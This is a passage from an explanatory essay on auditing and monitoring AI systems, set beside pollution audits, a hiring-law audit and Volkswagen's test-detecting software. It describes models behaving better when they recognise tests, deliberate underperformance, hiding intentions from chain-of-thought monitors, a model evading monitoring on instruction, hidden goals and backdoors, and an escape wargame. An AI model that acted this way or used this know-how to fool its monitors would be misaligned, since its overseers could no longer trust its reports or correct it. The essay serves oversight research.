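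Even an honest auditor may not have enough access to judge the software. Most employers lease it, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants with standard equipment, so a second team could repeat the measurements and show where the first had been wrong.

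The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", with faults in how the city handled complaints and reviewed employers. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that city staff reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17. If those 17 were real and included the one the city flagged, the city caught at most 6% of the problems.

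Enforcement also relied on complaints, and there were only two in two years, according to the same post. Applicants can complain only if they know that software screened them, and they are supposed to learn this from the notices that so few employers posted. Employers that posted no notice were therefore unlikely to draw the complaints that were supposed to expose them. The city has since promised changes, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells the audits that the law requires.

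The software in these cases mostly scores or ranks job applicants, so the study reveals little about monitoring a capable agent. But an AI company's silence is just as ambiguous as an employer's. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, missed them, or decided that they didn't count, as OpenAI did with the German wiki site. Requiring a report either way would help, because an investigator could then test an employer's statement that it uses no such software, or an AI company's statement of how many alerts its monitor raised and how it classified them.

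### Promises to the White House

Voluntary commitments have no authority behind them. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly on safety. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two team members independently scored all 16 companies on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

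The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored 0%.

These scores measure published evidence, so a zero is ambiguous, like a missing audit report in New York. A company may protect its weights very well and say nothing, and there are good reasons not to describe defences in detail. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each published something about their security, which makes it harder to excuse the others for publishing nothing.

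High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that worked against the same commitment. They had little choice, since nobody can say precisely when a company has fulfilled a promise to work on "protecting children".

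The study can't show that the promises changed anything, because it has no comparison group and no scores from before 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only two showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Companies seem to have mostly kept the promises that required little of them, though the missing evidence makes it impossible to be sure.

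The White House had no arrangement for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require a public account of what each company did, perhaps after six months. These changes would make scoring much easier, but they wouldn't penalize companies that fell short. In Gujarat, accurate information made little difference to plants that faced no serious penalty.

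### A commitment its author can change

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy used to include an unusually demanding pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

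Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, because one company's pause protects the public only from that company's models, and a competitor could reach the same capabilities a few months later with less caution.

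But the same competition existed, at least in rough form, when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. The new version removes the promise in that situation. Anyone who had relied on the old policy as a reason to do without legislation would now have lost that protection, with no say in the change.

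The company being regulated could change the control loop's target, so it controlled this rule all along. Putting a framework into law only partly solves this problem. California's SB 53, for example, lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Public rules have the advantage that everyone can see when they change. Journalists could compare the old and new versions within days, which they couldn't have done with a private intention. A company may also stop without having made a pledge, as OpenAI did when it withdrew access to its long-running model, but outsiders can't rely on that.

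### Volkswagen and the official test

The Gujarat engineers could trust their repeat readings because a chimney's emissions don't depend on who measures them. But plants knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance and could have run their equipment more cleanly on those days. Volkswagen automated this kind of deception with software that detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them.

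The US Environmental Protection Agency set out the case in a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, going back to the 2009 model year. Volkswagen later said that around 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

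The official test was strict, precise and repeatable, but it failed to detect the problem for about six years, and more testing of the same sort would have produced more passes. Engineers at West Virginia University, who had no particular suspicion of Volkswagen, discovered the problem while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, from another maker, was mostly within the limit.

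Their report appeared in 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall that fixed little. It didn't admit to the software until September 2015, after the Californian and federal authorities refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, so the measurement needed a penalty behind it, as in Gujarat.

### AI models that recognise a test

Language models can sometimes recognise tests too, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Engineers don't have to program this ability, because the text that models learn from includes descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often look artificial. For example, a scenario might include a file containing evidence of fraud and an open email account, a coincidence that would make many people suspicious.

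Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one example of each kind, it would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these figures are better evidence that models have this ability than of how strong it is now.

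Whether a model recognises a test matters only if it then behaves differently. Anthropic examined this in its 2025 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved modestly more in some tests. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on believing it was in a test, although suppressing part of a model's activity can have other effects too.

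By February 2026, the problem of models suspecting they are being tested had stopped an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo didn't think its results would be good evidence either way. Apollo was right to stop. An evaluator paid to produce a verdict might have reported only the clean result.

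Counts of such remarks are also hard to interpret, because a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them. If such remarks become less common from one model to the next, the new model may be detecting these signs less often, or just mentioning them less often. OpenAI's proposal to block further training above a set level of awareness therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

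Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, and investigators could eventually read the code. A model's tendency to behave better in tests differs because it can arise from training without anyone intending it, and nobody can trace it to a particular line of code. As with Volkswagen, the remedy is to measure behaviour in ordinary use. A monitor that reads an agent's live work does this, so a model gains much less from behaving well only in tests. But such a monitor finds the violation after release, when it may have only seconds to prevent the damage.

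Monitors may also recognise tests, since most of them are language models. If a monitor looks harder at cases that seem staged, it will catch a larger share of planted violations than of real ones. Testers can reduce this risk by building the planted cases from real sessions and mixing them into live work unannounced, much as the engineers in Gujarat did with their visits.

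## Experiments on what an AI monitor is shown

Researchers who study AI monitors can change one thing and run the same monitor on the same cases again, whereas the economists in Gujarat changed four things at once. Several recent experiments that change only what the monitor can read suggest that this often matters more than which model is the monitor.

### Judging with and without the source

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious, and when Kumar and colleagues showed it to a judge without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When they also showed the judge the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

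Their experiments repeat this comparison on a large scale. A "blind" judge gets the output, sometimes with the question. An "informed" judge also gets the material the output had to be consistent with, such as the retrieved passages, the news article behind a summary or the instructions behind a response. Both judges use the same model, prompt and scoring. The seven public datasets cover question answering, summaries, translation, fact-checking, instruction following and arithmetic. Each came with human annotations, an answer key or a similar record of what was correct, so the researchers didn't have to decide what counted as an error.

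The design comes from Ashby, who held that a regulator needs a stated goal, information about the disturbance, enough variety in its responses, a channel that can carry its reports, and a model of what it regulates. A blind judge lacks information about the disturbance, so it is an error-controlled regulator, like a thermostat.

The clearest result is that showing an AI judge the relevant document improved its accuracy far more than switching to a better model. Three models judged 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, where guessing scores 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document the models' scores differed by at most 0.022.

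Showing the judge the source sometimes helps by reducing false alarms rather than by revealing more errors. In a set of news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it also caught slightly fewer of the errors than before. A judge without evidence seems to flag nearly everything, which would quickly exhaust anyone who had to read its reports.

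In some cases, showing the judge the source made little difference or made its performance worse. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. For two kinds of translation out of English, it lowered the judge's recall by 7 to 11 points.

Other results depend on how detected errors are counted. When a judge gives its complaints in free text, researchers need a way to decide whether each one identifies a real error. Kumar and colleagues used another model to decide this for one set of assistants' answers, and found that showing the judge the source raised recall from 65% to 91%. When they instead counted any complaint that quoted the faulty words, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it, because a judge that quotes almost everything will usually include the faulty words. The results on labelled claims avoid this problem and deserve more weight.

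### Why a more capable judge can't fill the gap

The reply about building costs is wrong if the passages contain a price and right if they don't. A blind judge sees identical text either way, so it must flag the reply with the same probability, p, in both cases. Over many such pairs, its recall is p and its false-positive rate is also p. Its balanced accuracy is therefore:

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 0.5

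The most capable judge imaginable would do no better than a coin. Information theorists call the general version of this the data-processing inequality. If the source S can affect the verdict V only through the text T that the judge reads, then:

I(S; V) ≤ I(S; T)

Here I(S; V) is how much information the verdict carries about the source. A judge can lose some of that information as it reads, but it can't add information about the source that wasn't in the text. Janssen's log of two agents also failed for this reason, since it was identical whether or not the secrets had leaked.

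Real blind judges do slightly better than chance, probably because they already have some relevant knowledge. A judge may know roughly what building work costs and suspect that some passage would have mentioned it. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the closeness of the three blind scores a plateau, not a proven limit, and a model that knew more might do better on public facts. But general knowledge doesn't include what a company's private files contain or which branches a user meant to delete, and an agent's monitor often needs to know such things.

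Checking an answer for internal contradictions doesn't help much either. When the researchers gave the blind judge a tool for detecting them, false alarms fell by about two-thirds, but recall also fell, from 65% to 30%. Most of the faulty answers were internally consistent but contradicted their sources.

### Choosing the right evidence

Showing a judge more material can make it less accurate. The news dataset included a good human-written summary of each article. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge this summary along with the article, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, and the judge flagged 70% of correct sentences instead of 31%. They suspect that the judge compared the summary it was checking with the human-written one because that was easier than searching the article. Two good summaries often mention different facts, so a judge that relies on one will flag correct sentences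 in the other.

A reference helped when only one answer was acceptable. On factual questions, the judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the background material, and 0.919 with the correct answer.

Knowing the correct answer may not help a monitor check the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight monitors to find errors in 237 physics solutions written by three AI models. Giving the monitors the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The monitors got no better at catching faulty reasoning that led to the right answer, and may have got slightly worse.

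Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors false reference answers. When they presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often. When they presented a wrong answer alongside a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the monitor claimed to have found a mistake partway through the reasoning. The monitors seem to have largely compared answers and then found reasons. The finding about right answers with bad reasoning rests on only 24 solutions, and the lead author settled the labels for 16 of them. Still, it is a warning to companies that test monitors on problems with known answers, because an agent that passes its tests by cheating also produces a result that looks right.

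Irrelevant material can also be harmful. When Kumar and colleagues gave the monitor a source that belonged to another question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. With the true source, there were 7.5.

A judge doesn't need the whole source, though. Showing it only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of the recall, with slightly more false alarms. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint cut false alarms by about a seventh, with almost no drawback. The filtering result is encouraging for monitoring an agent's work over many hours, since a filter could pick out the relevant parts. But these were ordinary mistakes, and a filter might do much worse on an agent that had spread the evidence around.

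A small program can sometimes replace a large language model as the judge. One that only checks whether a sentence follows from another matched the informed language model at finding errors in answers based on retrieved text, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries, flagging 92% of the correct ones because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

### When a system acts on the reports

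In the experiments so far, nothing acted on the judge's reports, so its mistakes did no harm. Kumar and colleagues next had models act on them. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. A judge reported on each response, and the model that wrote it then revised it. The program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revised responses met. The researchers ran similar tests on factual questions and arithmetic.

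| After one round of revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No report, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the blind judge's feedback was worse than no feedback. Revisions based on it fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 that the responses had already met, while models that received no report fixed 98 and broke 56. The harm accumulated over three rounds in a test with a smaller sample, where the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

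This blind judge couldn't see the instructions at all, which is an unusually bad condition for a monitor. In a follow-up, the researchers showed the judge what the user wanted but hid the detailed requirements, as if they were in a company's private policy. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. A judge from a different model family also made results worse when blind and better when informed.

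The results of the other two tests are less clear. On factual questions, the judge saw the question and lacked only the background material, as many deployed judges do. Accuracy fell, but it fell almost as much when the model was only told to revise. In arithmetic, only telling the model to revise lowered accuracy the most, perhaps because a model with no new information treats the request as a sign that its answer is wrong.

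Whether feedback helped seems to have depended mostly on how many of its complaints were correct. The perfect report on the instructions listed only real failures, and the model broke just 13 requirements when acting on it. A score from 1 to 5 helped less than no report, since it didn't identify what to fix. More detail wasn't enough, because a detailed report can contain many false complaints. In Ashby's terms, the channel's capacity limits how well the judge can regulate, but a large capacity doesn't make the reports true.

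*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a similar result, in which acting on an apparently accurate critic made a system less successful. The danger is greatest when a system rewrites good work in response to every complaint. Auto mode is less exposed because its monitor can only block an action.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact figures. The authors all work at one company, Hosho, and no person checked the scoring decisions. They wrote down their predictions before the relevant runs but kept them in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the criterion they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the predictions that tried to quantify Ashby's ideas failed. His theory seems to have been useful for choosing experiments but poor at predicting their measurements. The large gap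 between blind and informed judges on human-labelled claims doesn't depend on the theory and is the result most likely to hold up.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's actions, like its finished text, may not contain the information a monitor needs. For example, a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities may lack those abilities, or it may be underperforming on purpose. The wrong answers could be the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only actions can't tell which it is. The model's chain of thought might show the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives deliberate underperformance as an example of misbehaviour that actions alone don't reveal, though it finds that highly destructive actions are usually recognisable without further evidence.

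To measure how much a chain of thought reveals, OpenAI uses tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. In some tests, the experimenters add a hint to the task and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model's answer. In others, they ask which steps the model took to solve a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor may see the model's chain of thought, its actions or both.

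*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score is recall multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

On these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought generally revealed more. The tests with hints have an unavoidable weakness, which is that nobody can tell which wrong answers the hint caused, even if it clearly has an effect, such as raising the share of wrong answers from 20% to 60%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this point about the method in general.

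Developers who read a model's reasoning may be tempted to train on it. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the training rewards both. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on the danger that models learn to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. The monitor then reports fewer problems, which the developer may mistake for success. The safest course is to read the chain of thought without training on what it contains, but several developers have trained on it by accident.

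Davies and Bearman argue that chain-of-thought monitoring works only if five things are true:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text reflects the computation that actually produced the answer.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour in the text.
5. The text reveals more than the actions do.

The requirement that a model's written reasoning reflect its computation is especially hard to check. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification, or it may need the extra computing time that writing provides while the words mean little. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model that needs its chain of thought can still leave out what matters, although the study tested only harmless behaviour.

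### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, and it more often omits the evidence a monitor needs or writes no reasoning at all. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, much of the gap disappeared for the longer ones, but some remained. For example, mentioning a patient's opinion in a health question changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented the conclusion as if Astra had reached it independently.

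Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor read only actions, but part of the gain came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them less well. Monitors that could read everything did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

Astra also relies less on written reasoning than Sol does. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol can solve ones that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. If the trend is real, models will become capable of more misbehaviour without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

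Another warning sign is a model's ability to control its own reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about how to think, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time and Sol 16%. A model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between this control and what a monitor can detect depends on the instruction and the test, so control alone doesn't show how much harder a model is to monitor. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, and OpenAI concluded that its monitoring probably couldn't reliably catch deliberate underperformance.

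OpenAI doesn't yet know why control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, and that the model's architecture isn't responsible. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which can do more computing before it writes anything, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

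An unusual architecture doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the same kind of tests on an experimental version of Google's Gemma and found it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary version, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought. But concerns about monitoring extend beyond Astra. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop being able to do its present job within a year. This is one commentator's forecast, but the developers' reports also suggest that monitoring is getting harder.

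### Reasoning as one layer among several

OpenAI says it never meant the chain of thought to be the only safeguard. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend, the main protection, and monitoring an additional layer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The monitors OpenAI uses in practice also read actions. When the company instructed models to sabotage a copy of its own systems, monitors that could see the actions caught much more than monitors that read only the reasoning.

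This is a reasonable argument against treating the decline as a catastrophe. A company that reads everything an agent does can stop a destructive command even if the agent doesn't explain itself. But fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less, that its misbehaviour is harder to see, or both, and a model that reveals less makes the cause harder to identify. Reading actions also can't replace reading the chain of thought for detecting deliberate underperformance, because the reasoning was what distinguished it from honest failure.

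OpenAI says it won't accept further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show its models are aligned, and it has promised more details. A limit would be more useful if outsiders could check it. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers reports everything needed to follow the five conditions, though at least one developer has reported each item. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw chains of thought. OpenAI published its bad results and released Astra anyway, so publicity alone may not be enough to protect this kind of monitoring.

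### Reading activations

OpenAI is also looking into monitors that read a model's activations. These have the advantage of not depending on what the model writes. They also need little computing power, whereas *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that text monitors can add considerable delay and computation.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe one of the larger tests. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false, usually because something earlier in the conversation contradicted it. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise these falsehoods. To monitor an agent, they inserted a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", then "Yes",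 and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. If the agent has been doing something forbidden, "No" is a lie, and the model's activations on that answer should resemble its activations on other lies.

The researchers tested this on agents with secret instructions to do something harmful alongside an ordinary task. Given one harmful and one harmless action, the best probe ranked the harmful one as more suspicious 98.7% of the time on one benchmark and 98.0% on another. The best text monitors that read only actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The improvement is small, but the probes cost far less to run.

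The comparison has some limits. The text monitors weren't allowed to read the agent's chain of thought, and one of the comparisons left out some leading commercial models because they refused too many requests. On one benchmark, the inserted question was specifically about a "hidden side task", which the experimenters had planted. A company that didn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect couldn't ask such a specific question.

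In another, more impressive experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so its denial is a lie and the other's is true. Once the chain of thought is removed, the transcripts look alike, and by the argument about blind judges no text monitor could separate them. The probe caught 94% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 3%, so the activations evidently contained a distinction that was missing from the text.

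Access to activations helps less when the text already contains the answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, in which tools that only questioned the models did better than tools that examined their internals. A probe may also learn something other than what its designers intended. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) discusses probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Some still worked when given activations from descriptions of the things the question mentioned, so they may have been detecting difficult topics rather than the model's uncertainty.

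A probe that ranks actions well can still raise too many false alarms. A 3% false-positive rate means about 300 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless actions. A probe could still serve as a filter that takes little compute and runs before a slower monitor, much like the quick filter in auto mode. Its users would have to retest it whenever the developer updated the model, because the model's activations may have changed.

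The probes in *Telling FIBS* also look only for statements that the model believes are false. An agent that deletes a colleague's branches because it misunderstood the request believes it did what the user asked, so its "No" isn't a lie, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. A monitor needs to see what the user asked for to catch that mistake.

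## Experiments on monitors weaker than the systems they check

The right evidence is useful only if the monitor can interpret it. Most companies can choose a monitor at least as capable as the agents they use, but the developer of the world's most capable model can't. That developer has to check its model with people, weaker models or copies of the same model, so it needs to know how much weaker a monitor can be and still be useful.

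### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turn oversight into a game. One player, Houdini, tries to get away with something, and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. They played up to 14 language models against one another in both roles and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

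p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard wins half its games against an opponent with the same rating, one in 11 (about 9%) when it is 400 points behind, and ten in 11 when it is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model was too weak to play properly, then rise with general ability, then level off once no better play was possible, as happens in noughts and crosses. A simple counting game mostly followed this pattern. They then tried four games that look more like oversight.

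| Game | Houdini's task | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | hide among five villagers and eliminate them | work out who the impostor is and vote them out | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | argue an assigned side of a question | judge which side is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | hide a flaw in a working program | say whether the program contains one | Houdini | 10.0% |
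| Wargames | play an AI that wants to escape from a company | play the company's monitor | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate of the four games, at 51.7%, but this is barely better than chance because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other three games, a player who moves at random almost never wins.

Engels and colleagues extrapolated these success rates from the lines they had fitted, assuming that the lines never level off. The general ratings of the 14 models ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far behind current models. The general finding that oversight gets harder as the gap widens is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

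### Chains of overseers

A developer could try to split a large gap in capability into smaller ones. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. Once people trust that model too, it checks the next, and so on up to the most capable. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The success rates in the table already include these intermediate steps wherever they would help.

Whether a chain helps depends on how a model's rating as a Guard compares with its rating as a Houdini. If the Guard rating is higher, the Guard has an advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the size of that advantage measures how much easier checking is than doing.

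Suppose the target is 600 points above the trusted model in general ability, and each of those points is worth one point in the game. A single overseer then plays at a disadvantage of 600 points minus its head start. In a chain of three links, each overseer faces a model only 200 points above it. With a head start of 400 points, each overseer is actually 200 points ahead in the game, and its chance of winning is:

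1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

All three have to win, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.44. The result is very different for smaller head starts.

| Guard's head start | Single overseer | Each link in a chain of three | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 24% | 76% | 44% |
| 200 points | 9% | 50% | 12.5% |
| none | 3% | 24% | 1.4% |

With a large head start, the chain nearly doubles the chance of success, but without one it cuts the chance by more than half. Engels and colleagues prove that a single overseer is the best choice when there is no head start. A chain therefore helps only when checking is easier than doing. Even then, adding links eventually stops helping. With the 400-point head start, a fourth link would lower the chance of success slightly, to 43%, because having more links that could fail would outweigh each link being easier.

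Even the best chain in the table fails more often than it succeeds. For three links to all hold 99% of the time, each has to hold about 99.7% of the time, which requires every overseer to be about 990 points ahead in the game. Even 99% may not be enough, because if a developer repeated the process for each new model, and one failure meant losing control permanently, the chance of at least one failure would pass 50% after 69 rounds.

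The multiplication treats the links as independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that real links might depend on one another in ways that make errors compound or shrink. A more basic problem is that the games test only detection. Finding a hidden flaw shows that the model that wrote it is dangerous, so someone has to correct that model and establish that the correction worked before promoting it to overseer.

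### Weak teachers and debating models

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model is trained on answers supplied by a weaker one. The strong models sometimes outperformed the weaker models that supplied the answers. A plausible explanation is that a strong model already has considerable knowledge and can learn the intended task from the answers without copying all of their mistakes.

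Researchers score this by the share of the gap between teacher and student that training recovers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student could get 80% with perfect training, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a pair of small models, which would be a score of about 65% in this example.

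In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same problem to AI agents. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it with a shared forum and access to a server that scored their attempts. After 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, they had recovered 97% of the gap. The agents probably had several times as many working hours as the two people, and they had a score to improve throughout. According to The Decoder's headline, the results "vanished in production", so a method that is nearly perfect on one pair of small models may be of little use on the models a company sells.

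In debate, two strong models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. The judge may miss a false claim, but the opposing model is capable enough to catch it, and its role is to point it out. Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that a judge's accuracy can improve when the debaters are stronger models, though each study tested only a few.

The Debate game in Engels and colleagues extends this to many more judges. The debaters had three rounds, and the judge couldn't see the source text. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. That's encouraging, but the design partly explains why the debaters' capability made no difference, since greater skill should help the honest side as much as the dishonest one. Each set also had only 20 questions, and on the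 fourth set neither judges nor debaters improved much. Engels and colleagues set aside two other concerns, that debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge and that some false positions may be easier to argue for.

### AI systems that audit other models

Unlike debaters, who are given a question, auditors often have to work out what to ask. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which the company trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers, who didn't know the goal, to investigate the model. Anthropic later gave the same exercise to an AI investigator that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internals.

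Working alone under realistic conditions, the investigator found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another system combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This was a large improvement but smaller than it could have been, since ten independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 75% of the time. Either the investigators kept making the same mistakes, or the system that combined their reports couldn't always identify the correct one. The 42% may also overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic had used this exercise to develop it.

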